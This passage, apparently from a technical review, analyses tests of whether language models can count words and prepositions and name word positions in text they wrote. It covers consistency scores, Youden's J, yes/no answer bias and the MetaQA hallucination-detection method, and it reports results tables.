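*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later measured the size of the errors by having three small models summarize government reports and then estimate the length of each summary. The errors grew with the length of the text. Inserting a running count from an external counter at the end of sentences helped the models keep to a requested length. For Qwen3-8B, the share of summaries within ten words of the target rose from 6% to 48%. This suggests that keeping count was a large part of the problem, since the model could evidently use a count when it had one.

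In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) prompted models to write a number before each word, counting down from the requested length to one. They deleted the numbers before measuring the text. For requests of 1 to 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 produced the exact length 1.9% of the time with an ordinary instruction and 94.2% of the time with the countdown. The reasoning model o4-mini, which works through a problem before answering, did so 41.6% of the time with the ordinary instruction.

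Training can also help. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) rewarded four small models for writing to length and trained them to count the words in their own outputs. Scores on three tests of length control rose by about 21 points on average. Most of this gain may be due to the reward, since the best reinforcement-learning method without the counting exercise scored less than five points lower.

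### Newer models

Newer models count short lists almost perfectly. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models counted the items in lists of up to 20 with 96% accuracy at 4 billion parameters and 100% at 9 billion. Running text is harder. Xie and Lee gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 single sentences and asked for the number of "tokens" in each. Accuracy was at least 95% for sentences of one or two words, but averaged below 20% for sentences of ten words. Some models may have counted word fragments instead of words, so their true ability could be higher. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that o1, an early reasoning model, was good at counting how often a given word appears in a paragraph, but its accuracy fell below 40% when it had to track three or more words through long paragraphs.

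The evidence on larger models released in 2026 covers writing to length, and none of it repeats the generate-then-verify test. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer simple questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Claude Opus 4.8 complied 82.3% of the time, and GPT-5.5, with reasoning turned off, complied 62.7% of the time. The average for 11 models was 49.5%. Many of the failures were probably near misses, because six of the models averaged 47% on the exact lengths but 89.4% when any length from 8 to 12 words was allowed.

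The wording of the request also affected compliance. When Zhan and colleagues replaced "Answer using exactly N words" with "Avoid using any number of words other than N", average compliance fell to 28.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 54.7% to 4.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell by only about three points. This is a problem for any test that takes its expected answer from the instruction, because rephrasing the instruction can change how often that answer matches the text.

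Some of the newest models still have difficulty keeping long documents within a word limit. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), models wrote military planning briefs with a limit of 3,000 words. Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded the limit in all 30 briefs, Claude Opus 5 in 27 of 30 and Claude Fable 5.1 in 39 of 50. GPT-6 Astra stayed within it in all 50 attempts, but its briefs had between 2,146 and 2,504 words. A model can stay under a limit without counting accurately if it stops well short.

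## Counting prepositions after moving a sentence

Tan and colleagues first applied the consistency score to prepositions, using the 100 paragraphs that each of the seven models had written for the word-counting task.

### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose a model has written this paragraph, which is shorter than the real ones: "The ferry left at noon. It carried a crate of oranges to the island. A boy on the pier waved until it disappeared behind the rocks."

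1. The tester gives the model the paragraph and asks, "How many prepositions appear in the following paragraph?" The model answers 6.
2. The tester cuts the first sentence and pastes it at the end. The paragraph now reads: "It carried a crate of oranges to the island. A boy on the pier waved until it disappeared behind the rocks. The ferry left at noon."
3. In a separate run, the tester asks the same question about the new version. The model answers 4.
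4. Since 6 and 4 differ, the paragraph scores 0.

The words "at", "of", "to", "on" and "behind" are prepositions here by any usual definition. "Until" is a borderline case, like "before" in "before she left". The true count is therefore 5 or 6 and is the same for both versions, so the answer 4 is wrong.

### Why the tester doesn't need a definition

Moving the sentence lets the tester check for consistency without deciding whether "until" is a preposition. A model that counts it as one should answer 6 both times, and a model that doesn't should answer 5 both times. With an answer key, the tester would have to choose one count and mark the other model wrong.

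Such choices can noticeably affect results. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini matched human part-of-speech labels for about 90% of the words in 25 sentences. Many of the mismatches were differences in convention, where the model's label was arguably correct.

The model has to use the same definition of "preposition" in both runs, but Tan and colleagues' question didn't give one. Some of the disagreements may therefore come from the model counting a word like "until" in one run but not the other.

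The rewrite can also fail when a word's part of speech depends on the sentence before it. In "She opened the atlas. She looked up the street", "looked up" means "searched for", and in many grammars "up" would be a particle, not a preposition. If the two sentences are swapped, "She looked up the street" seems to describe where she was looking, and "up" is a preposition. Such cases are probably rare, because most prepositions can be identified from their own sentence.

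### The scores

The table gives the seven consistency scores. Tan and colleagues did not report uncertainty, so the 95% intervals use a standard formula for proportions (Wilson's) with 100 paragraphs per model. The last column is for the preposition version of dual generation, in which the model writes a second paragraph that should have as many prepositions as the first.

| Model | Consistency score | 95% interval | Agreement in dual generation |
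|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.93 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.66 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.62 | 0.52–0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.45 | 0.36–0.55 | 0.35 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.23–0.41 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4 | 0.30 | 0.22–0.40 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.13–0.29 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | 0.04–0.15 | 0.20 |

A sample of 100 can't separate Qwen1.5-7B from GPT-4, but chance in the choice of paragraphs can't explain the gap between GPT-4 and Llama2-7B.

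GPT-3.5 gave different counts for 92 of its 100 paragraphs. A model that picked at random from a dozen equally likely numbers would give different counts about as often. By the error bound, at least 92 of GPT-3.5's 200 answers were wrong, so its average accuracy was at most 54%. Even if the move had changed the true count in five of the paragraphs, the minimum average error would only fall from 0.46 to 0.435.

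For Llama2-7B, the bound implies only that at least 7 of the 200 answers are wrong, so the model's accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 96.5%.

### Why Llama2-7B scored higher than GPT-4

Llama2-7B is a small model from 2023, and the GPT-4 version in the experiment was newer and far more capable overall. This ranking would be very surprising if the consistency score measured skill at finding prepositions.

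True counts would show how many of Llama2-7B's 93 agreed answers were right, but Tan and colleagues did not report any for prepositions. Producing such counts takes more work than counting words. One task in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) uses letters written between 1690 and 1784. One annotator labelled the words, a second checked the labels, and they resolved unclear cases together.

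Accuracy is unlikely to explain Llama2-7B's consistency, since the model never gave a correct count in the word-counting task. *Linguistic Blind Spots of Large Language Models* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) found that even Llama3-70b, the most capable model tested, made notable errors in finding grammatical structures, such as failing to recognise verb phrases. Prepositions may be easier to find than verb phrases, but there is little reason to expect near-perfect counts from Llama2-7B, which is smaller and older.

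Llama2-7B may instead have given the same few numbers for most paragraphs. Tan and colleagues could have checked this with the answers they already had, by pairing each answer about an original paragraph with an answer about the rewrite of a different paragraph. Suppose a model answers "12" for 80 paragraphs and "10" for the other 20. Two answers about unrelated paragraphs match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so a consistency score of 0.68 would be no better than chance for that model.

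Dual generation allows a rough version of this check because it compares answers about two different paragraphs. Llama2-7B's answers matched in 66% of these pairs. If the two answers were independent, one number would have to make up at least 66% of its answers to produce that many matches. This would explain much, but not all, of its consistency, since 0.93 is well above 0.66. Its score of 0.00 on a task where the edit should have changed the answer also suggests that it tends to repeat its answers.

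Five of the seven models were consistent more often across two different paragraphs than across two arrangements of the same paragraph. The difference could be chance for GPT-4, Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B, but it is probably too large to be chance for GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B. This is hard to explain if the consistency comes from counting, because a model can also make a mistake when writing a second paragraph with the right number of prepositions. As with the word counts, the models may have copied much of the first paragraph into the second.

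Later work shows that wrong counts can be regular. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B tended to answer "12" for lists of 11 common words and "14" for lists of 15. A model that errs this way might well repeat its wrong answer after a tester reordered the list. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked more than 100 model variants to count repeated symbols. Every variant failed beyond some length, and the wrong answers clustered on round numbers such as 500.

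### Repeated questions and sampling settings

Tan and colleagues also did not report asking about the unchanged paragraph twice. Doing so would show how much of the disagreement was random for the five open models, which ran at default settings. The two GPT models ran at temperature zero, so moving the sentence probably caused most of their disagreement.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, included such a check in a test where models judge material they have written. They ran each of 200 items five times, and on average 92.3% of an item's runs gave its most common result. Preposition counts might vary more, because a count has more possible answers than a typical judgement.

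The unequal settings probably don't explain why Llama2-7B scored higher than GPT-4. Random variation usually makes two answers less likely to match, so it should have lowered Llama2-7B's score. At temperature zero the gap might have been wider. The settings matter more for Mistral-7B, whose score of 0.20 could partly reflect random variation. Running all seven models at temperature zero would make the scores easier to compare, although it would not make them a measure of accuracy.

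### Poor understanding or poor counting?

Tan and colleagues concluded from their experiments as a whole that a model "does not really understand its generated content". The preposition scores fit this conclusion, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the models count badly in any text. If that fully explains the scores, it made no difference to them that the models wrote the paragraphs themselves.

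Models count badly in text they didn't write. They lost count in Dai and Fan's sequences of repeated symbols, even though the sequences had no meaning to understand. Qwen2.5-32B also miscounted short lists of common words that the testers gave it.

Tan and colleagues may have made the task harder by asking for a total without telling the model to list the prepositions or count them one at a time. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) found that models made large errors when they stated the length of a text directly, and much smaller ones when they counted explicitly in short steps.

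A wrong total doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* also fitted a simple formula to Qwen2.5-32B's internal activations to predict the number of words in a list. Rounded to a whole number, the prediction was right at least 85% of the time at every length except 12, where it was right 75% of the time. At some odd lengths, the model's written answers were right at most 25% of the time. Much of the failure therefore seems to occur when the model turns the information into an answer. This result is for lists, and finding prepositions in a paragraph also requires grammar.

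### The same test on text by others

A tester could separate the two explanations by giving each model paragraphs by other authors as well as its own. If a model is just as inconsistent about those, its inconsistency is not specific to its own writing.

Comparing a model's two scores is not enough, because one author's paragraphs may be easier than another's. The solution is to have two models each answer questions about both sets. Let C(A, B) be model A's consistency score on paragraphs by model B. If the effects of the reader, the text and authorship simply add up, and authorship helps both models equally, the advantage of having written the text is

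advantage = ½ × [C(A, A) + C(B, B) − C(A, B) − C(B, A)]

Suppose GPT-4 scores 0.30 on its own paragraphs and 0.35 on Llama3-8B's, while Llama3-8B scores 0.62 on its own and 0.57 on GPT-4's. Both models score 0.05 higher on Llama3-8B's paragraphs, so those paragraphs are easier. This explains why GPT-4 does worse on its own text and Llama3-8B does better. The advantage on their own text is ½ × (0.30 + 0.62 − 0.35 − 0.57) = 0.

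With 100 paragraphs for each combination, the 95% margin of error on this advantage would be about 9 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 would take about 1,000 paragraphs for each. The tester would also need the correct counts, since a model might repeat its mistakes more often on familiar text, which would raise its consistency but not its accuracy.

No later study seems to have repeated the preposition test in this way, but several have compared the two kinds of text on other tasks. In the largest, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), models judged whether solutions to problems with known answers were correct. The researchers measured how much more often accepted solutions were correct than solutions in general. This gain was smallest when models checked their own work and largest when they checked work from unrelated models. Models that were better at solving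 the problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions that they or a related model had written.

Authorship was a disadvantage in that study, but the result may not carry over to counting prepositions. A wrong solution contains reasoning that the model accepted when writing it and may accept again. The paragraph about the ferry makes no claim about its prepositions, so it contains no such mistake to accept.

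Other comparisons gave mixed results. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) asked 15 models whether texts were machine-written. Overall, the models were no better at detecting their own texts than those of other models from the same generation, but four, including Claude Opus 4.7, were significantly better. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain five models were about each next token as they processed a text. All five were less uncertain about their own text than about any other model's. In a wider comparison by size, the effect was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. Large models may therefore process their own paragraphs differently, but lower uncertainty about the next token would not necessarily help them count.

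A model may also treat a text differently depending on where it appears in the conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The 14 open models tested without extended reasoning recovered from errors 64.5% less often, on average, when the errors were in the reply. At that rate, a model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would recover from about 28 in its own reply. Tsui attributes the gap to the text's place in the conversation and makes no claim about authorship, since the model hadn't written the inserted errors in either case. A tester comparing a model's own paragraphs with other people's should therefore put both in the user's message.

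## Edits that should change the answer: word positions and dates

Llama2-7B's consistency score of 0.93 for prepositions may only mean that it gave most paragraphs the same few numbers. A rewrite that preserves the number of prepositions can't expose this habit, because the test counts a repeated answer as consistent, but an edit that changes the number can. If the tester adds "in the morning" to a paragraph, the paragraph has one more preposition, so a model that repeats its old count is wrong about at least one version.

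### The inconsistency formula

For edits of this kind, Tan and colleagues score one text by

d(x) = 1[ LLM(q, x) ≠ LLM(q, τ̂(x)) ]

The symbols mean the same as in the consistency formula, except that τ̂ ("tau hat") is an edit that always changes the true answer to q. The inconsistency score, D, is the average of d(x) over all texts. Despite the name, a high score is good. The average error is at least (1 − D)/2, by the same reasoning as in the error bound for consistency.

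Passing this test again proves little, because counts of 14 and 9 differ, as they should after the edit, but both may be wrong. A model can also pass either test without counting. One that always answers "12" has a consistency score C of 1 and a D of 0, while one that picks at random from twelve numbers has a C of about 0.08 and a D of about 0.92. C + D is 1 for both models and 2 for a model that counts correctly, but it is also 2 for a model that always counts two too many.

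Pairing edits that should preserve the answer with edits that should change it predates the self-knowledge test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted metamorphic testing to language software and proposed two kinds of test that need no answer key. In an "invariance test" the output should stay the same, and in a "directional expectation test" it should change in a specified way. Adding "in the morning" allows a directional test, because the count should rise by exactly one. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses both kinds of test on models that rate how well a caption fits an image. It measures how far the rating moves after a paraphrase and how often it falls after an edit that makes the caption wrong about an object, colour or number.

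Answer-changing edits can also expose memorised solutions. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) subtly changed the conditions of 158 elementary reasoning problems so that the familiar solution no longer applied. The models' average scores fell by more than 50%.

### Naming the i-th word

For their word-position tests, Tan and colleagues reused 100 paragraphs from each model, written to contain a chosen keyword a set number of times. They asked the model for the i-th word of each paragraph, where i was a small random number, then edited the paragraph and asked again.

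Take the sentence "The old ferry left the island at noon" and let i be 4. The right answer is "left". The three edits work as follows:

- Adding a word: the tester puts "Yesterday" at the front and asks for the fifth word, which is still "left".
- Deleting a word: the tester removes "The" and asks for the third word, which is still "left".
- Replacing a word: the tester changes "left" to "candle" and asks for the fourth word again, which is now "candle".

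Adding or deleting a word would change the fourth word to "ferry" or "the", so the tester adjusts the number in the question to keep the answer the same. A model then passes by naming the same word twice. Only replacing the word changes the right answer. That test is stricter than the inconsistency formula because the model has to name "candle", not just a different word.

The table shows how four habits would fare on this sentence.

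| What the model does | Original, 4th word | Word added, 5th word | Word deleted, 3rd word | Word replaced, 4th word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts correctly | left | left (pass) | left (pass) | candle (pass) |
| Always answers "noon" | noon | noon (pass) | noon (pass) | noon (fail) |
| Counts two words too far | island | island (pass) | island (pass) | island (fail) |
| Always names the fourth word | left | ferry (fail) | the (fail) | candle (pass) |

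These are the scores that Tan and colleagues published:

| Model | Word added | Word deleted | Word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Only the new word counts as a pass, so the replacement score is the model's accuracy on the edited paragraphs. Llama2-7B never named the right word, yet its answers matched in 99 of 100 pairs after an addition and 94 after a deletion. This is much clearer evidence than its preposition score that a model can be consistent and wrong. An out-of-place word like "candle" may be easier to pick out than an ordinary one, in which case the replacement scores overstate how well the models find words by position.

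### A fixed answer or a misplaced count

Two habits in the table fit Llama2-7B's results. It may have given one fixed answer per paragraph, whatever position the tester asked about. The keyword is an obvious candidate because it recurs throughout the text. Or it may have used the number in the question but always named a word the same distance from the right one. Always naming the fourth word and counting from the wrong end don't fit, because both would usually fail after an addition or a deletion.

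Tan and colleagues report that every model did badly on at least one task, but they do not say whether the errors come from giving a fixed answer or from counting from the wrong place. A tester could find out by asking for the third and the sixth word of the same paragraph. A model with a fixed answer would name the same word both times, while one that counts from the wrong place would name two words three places apart.

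Both habits occur in newer models. Dai and Fan (2026) tested 205 models on symbol counting in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. Some wrong totals again fell on round numbers, while others missed the true count by a constant amount. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors on sequences too long for it to count reliably. Fixed answers also appear when models look up items by position. In *The Position Curse*, Qwen3.5-4B was asked about positions counted from the end of a list and kept giving the same few answers regardless of the position.

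Counting from the start has become much easier for models. In lists of 20 letters, the Qwen3.5 models in *The Position Curse* found the requested item 22.9% of the time at 2 billion parameters and 83.9% at 9 billion, and larger models from other families came close to 100%. Counting from the end remained hard. The 9-billion-parameter model found the right item only 16.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last of four letters 27% of the time. These models answered without reasoning first. Allowing a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to reason raised its average accuracy over four kinds of lookup from 63% to 94%.

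A tester repeating the experiment today would therefore learn more by asking for word positions counted from the end of the paragraph. The tester would also have to make the edits there, adding a word at the end and then asking for the position one further from the end.

### Why averaging the scores misleads

Tan and colleagues averaged the three word-position scores with the preposition score. Llama2-7B came first with 0.72, ahead of Llama3-8B with 0.50 and GPT-4 with 0.48. A model can raise three of the four scores, and therefore the average, by repeating itself. Ranking the models by their worst word-position score reverses the result, with GPT-4 first at 0.40 and Llama2-7B last at 0.00.

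### A birthday and the day before

In one task, a model names a celebrity born on a given date, such as 5 May 1961, and then says whether that person was born on that date. The expected answer is "yes". Tan and colleagues then moved the date back by one day, to 4 May, and asked again, which changed the expected answer to "no". They used 100 dates.

| Model | Score, requested date | Score, day before | Sum |
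|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.65 | 0.43 | 1.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.26 | 1.03 |

The score for the requested date is the share of "yes" answers. The meaning of the score for the day before is less clear. The printed formula defines it as the share of people for whom the model's two answers differ, but Gemma's results make that hard to believe. Gemma said "yes" to the requested date for 15 people, so at most 15 pairs can be a "yes" followed by a "no". If 84 pairs differed, at least 69 would be a "no" followed by a "yes", so Gemma would have rejected the requested date and accepted the day before for more than two thirds of the people it named.

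The numbers make more sense if the score is the share of "no" answers to the altered date. On that reading, Gemma said "yes" to 15 of the requested dates and 16 of the altered ones. Llama3-8B's scores also support this reading, because under the formula it would have preferred the day before for at least 40 people. Tan and colleagues do not describe the score this way, so this reading is an inference from the results.

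This reading would explain the sums. If a model answers "yes" with probability y whatever the date, it scores y on the requested dates and 1 − y on the altered ones, so the two scores add up to 1. The seven sums lie between 0.93 and 1.08, as expected if the models answer "yes" about equally often to both dates. On this reading, Mistral-7B nearly always answers "yes" and Gemma usually answers "no".

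Tan and colleagues also used the requested date in their main experiment, and concluded that models usually show good consistency on this task. Mistral-7B had the best score, 0.92, but it accepted the wrong date just as readily, which changes what the scores for the requested date mean.

### Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1

Medical testing has a standard way to separate the ability to tell two cases apart from a general leaning towards one answer. Sensitivity is the share of cases that should get a "yes" and do. Specificity is the share of cases that should get a "no" and do. Youden's J combines them:

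J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect test has a J of 1. A model that says "yes" with the same probability y in every case has J = y + (1 − y) − 1 = 0, whatever y is. J also equals the rate of "yes" answers when "yes" is right minus the rate of "yes" answers when "yes" is wrong.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend using J, or J rescaled to run from 0 to 1, to choose a model to judge other models' outputs. In one of their examples, 8.3% of outputs break a safety rule. Judge A catches 76% of these and clears 85% of the rest, while judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. Judge B is more accurate overall, at 0.90 against 0.85, because most outputs are harmless. Judge A has the higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49, and is better at distinguishing outputs that break the rule from those that don't.

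Tan and colleagues ran a similar pair of tests on maths. In the first, they asked the model to write a hard high-school question with a given answer, such as 10 cm, and then asked whether that answer was correct. The second added an answer-changing edit. They don't describe the edit, but it presumably altered the proposed answer. The table gives J for both tasks, assuming the second score in each is the share of "no" answers.

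| Model | Maths, intended answer | Maths, after the edit | J, maths | J, dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.68 | −0.01 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

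With 100 dates per model, the 95% margin of error on J for the date task is between 0.07 and 0.14, so none of the seven values is distinguishable from zero. For maths, all seven values are above zero by more than their margin, although Mistral-7B's is only just so.

Tan and colleagues concluded that no model did well on both the consistency and the inconsistency checks, and took this as further evidence that models do not understand what they write. Their conclusion is fair for the dates but too broad for the maths, where Gemma accepted 93% of the intended answers and, on the inferred reading, rejected 75% of the altered ones. In the date task, Gemma leaned towards "no" and showed no ability to tell a birthday from the day before, but this leaning was not a general habit, since it accepted most of the intended maths answers.

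### When both answers should be "no"

A J near zero in the date task doesn't prove that the models failed to recall the birthdays. Moving the date changes the right answer only if the person was born on one of the two days. If the model named someone born in another month, "no" is right both times, and the edit does not meet the condition on τ̂. Tan and colleagues did not check the birthdays, so Gemma may have named the wrong people and then correctly answered "no" for both dates.

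If a model answers "yes" to both dates, at least one answer is wrong, because nobody has two birthdays. If Mistral-7B accepted 92 of 100 requested dates and 96 of 100 altered ones, it accepted both for at least 88 people, so at least 88 of its 200 answers were wrong. A tester could remove the ambiguity by looking up the birthdays and keeping only the people whom the model had matched to the right date.

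The maths scores have a similar weakness, since a question may not have the answer that the instructions requested. If only 24 of GPT-4's 100 questions had the requested answer, and GPT-4 checked every question perfectly, it would accept 24 intended answers and reject nearly all the altered ones. Those results would almost exactly match its actual scores, so its J of 0.23 could reflect badly written questions rather than poor checking. The scores may also overstate some models' ability, because an altered answer could be easy to reject without solving the problem, for instance if it had the wrong unit.

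Comparisons make better question pairs. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" They filtered out ambiguous pairs, so that one answer had to be "yes" and the other "no". When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said "no" in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly said "no" in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those 126 runs, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart.

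Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs of questions, running each question ten times. They counted a pair as a failure if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed the model's general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. Failure rates ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. This leaning may not be the whole cause, since reversing a question could also change which facts a model recalls. But the researchers found partial traces of the leaning in the models' internal activations before the reasoning began.

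### Yes-bias and no-bias in other tests

Models differ in which answer they favor. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, expected them to share the human tendency to agree, but in English they tended to answer "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Changing a neutral question ("Valid" or "Void"?) into a yes-or-no question ("Is this clause valid?") increased the number of negative answers ("Void" or "no") by 31% to 203% across five models. Four of the five also said "no" more often when the question was "Do you disagree?", where "no" means agreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

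Such leanings can also distort tests in which the answer should stay the same. *FormInv* (2026) measured whether models judge a theorem the same way in different wordings. Most of its theorems were true, so a model that favoured "true" could have seemed to recognise the theorem in each wording. To rule this out, the study added balanced sets of true and false statements. The two models it reports on were much more consistent about the false statements, at 86% and 82%, than about the true ones.

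Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found strong leanings in recent models too. They asked 29 models whether simple inferences hold, for instance whether someone who will "probably" be at a party "might" be there. They scored each model by its "competence floor", the lower of its accuracy on questions where "yes" is right and its accuracy on questions where "no" is right. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that answers at random has a floor of 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5.

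J measures whether a model tells the two cases apart. The floor is a harsher measure because it also penalises the model for leaning towards one answer. GPT-4's maths scores of 0.24 and 0.99 give a floor of 0.24, well below what a coin toss would score, but its J of 0.23 shows that its answers depended on which solution it was given.

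## Restating and negating a factual claim to detect fabrication

In the birthday and maths tasks, a model had to accept its own answer and reject an altered one. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun et al., 2025) uses the same two checks to detect fabrications, meaning false answers to factual questions (usually called hallucinations). In its method, MetaQA, a model answers a question, restates and negates its answer in several ways, and judges whether each version is true. The model should answer "yes" to the restatements and "no" to the negations. If it often doesn't, MetaQA flags the original answer. The method needs no answer key, search engine or access to the model's internals, so testers can also use it on commercial models.

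### How MetaQA scores an answer

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the question in a short, factual sentence.
2. It writes restatements and negations of that sentence. For example, it might turn "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan" into "Japan's favourite sport is baseball" and "Baseball is not Japan's favourite sport".
3. It judges each rewrite independently of the others, replying "yes" (true), "no" (false) or "not sure".
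4. Each rewrite gets 0 points for the expected verdict, 1 for the opposite verdict and 0.5 for "not sure".

With N restatements and M negations, the hallucination score is

H = (points for restatements + points for negations) / (N + M)

MetaQA flags the answer if H is at least a chosen threshold, 0.5 by default.

In the terms used so far, the property is whether the statement is true, a restatement is a property-preserving rewrite, and a negation is an answer-changing edit. The model has already asserted the claim, so its original answer counts as a first "yes".

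In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, the question was what percentage of the brain a human typically uses. The model gave the mythical figure of about 10%, when the right answer is virtually all of it. These verdicts on ten rewrites reproduce the published score:

| Rewrite | Verdict | Number | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | no | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Restatement | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
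| Negation | yes | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Negation | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negation | not sure | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

H is 7.5/10 = 0.75, so MetaQA flags the answer. (The paper lists nine of the verdicts. The "yes" to a restatement is inferred from the score.) The negation judged "no" was faulty because it repeated the original claim, saying that 90% of the brain is typically unused. The model was right to reject it, but under the rule, "no" is the expected response to a negation, so the verdict added nothing to H. If the sentence had been scored as a restatement, H would have been 0.85.

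When the numbers of restatements and negations are equal, H equals (1 − J)/2, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Sensitivity is the share of restatements judged "yes" and specificity is the share of negations judged "no", with each "not sure" counting as half. In the example these are 0.2 and 0.3, so J is −0.5. The default threshold therefore flags an answer when J is zero or negative, which means the model accepts its own claim no more readily than the opposite. A model that says "yes" to everything always gets an H of 0.5, so yes-bias can't make a false answer look well supported, but it would cause MetaQA to flag true answers too.

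### Comparison with asking the question again

Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that samples several new answers to the same question and measures how well they support the first. According to the survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), the method is based on the idea that a model with knowledge of the subject will give answers containing similar facts, while invented details should vary.

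The comparison used 1,582 questions:

- 817 from TruthfulQA, which is designed to draw out common misconceptions. Yang and colleagues updated the answer key for 238 of them.
- 610 from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts.
- 155 from FreshQA, which tests current knowledge. They kept only questions dated before 2023.

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The answer key served only to evaluate the two methods. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong answers that the method flags, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table gives the results for GPT-4o at the default threshold.

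| Dataset | MetaQA recall | SelfCheckGPT recall | MetaQA F1 | SelfCheckGPT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.459 | 0.216 | 0.567 | 0.320 |
| HotpotQA | 0.581 | 0.465 | 0.658 | 0.556 |
| FreshQA | 0.471 | 0.235 | 0.527 | 0.333 |
| Average | 0.504 | 0.306 | 0.584 | 0.403 |

For Mistral-7B, the average F1 was 0.435 with MetaQA and 0.205 with SelfCheckGPT. Across the four models, MetaQA's average F1 was higher by 0.154 to 0.368. MetaQA also used slightly fewer tokens than SelfCheckGPT, but about 15 times as many as GPT-4o's plain answer.

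A recall of 0.504 means that about half of GPT-4o's fabrications passed. The TruthfulQA figures are consistent with about 148 wrong answers out of 817. MetaQA flagged about 92 answers, of which 68 were wrong, and missed the other 80 wrong ones. Passing MetaQA therefore makes an answer only a little more trustworthy, since 11% of the 725 answers it let through were wrong, compared with 18% of all GPT-4o's answers. About 15% of the answers that SelfCheckGPT let through were wrong.

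F1 also depends on how often a model is wrong, so it is a poor guide to which model MetaQA suits best. GPT-3.5 got 55% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, so a method that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.55, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.71. MetaQA's F1 was only slightly higher, at 0.717, but its precision of 0.708 shows that it did distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SelfCheckGPT, which depends on variation among its answers. Yang and colleagues report that SelfCheckGPT did best at temperature 0.5 in preliminary runs, but they state that they ran all models at 0.1, where answers vary little. The threshold is a smaller concern, because MetaQA's F1 was 16% to 80% higher than SelfCheckGPT's at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.7.

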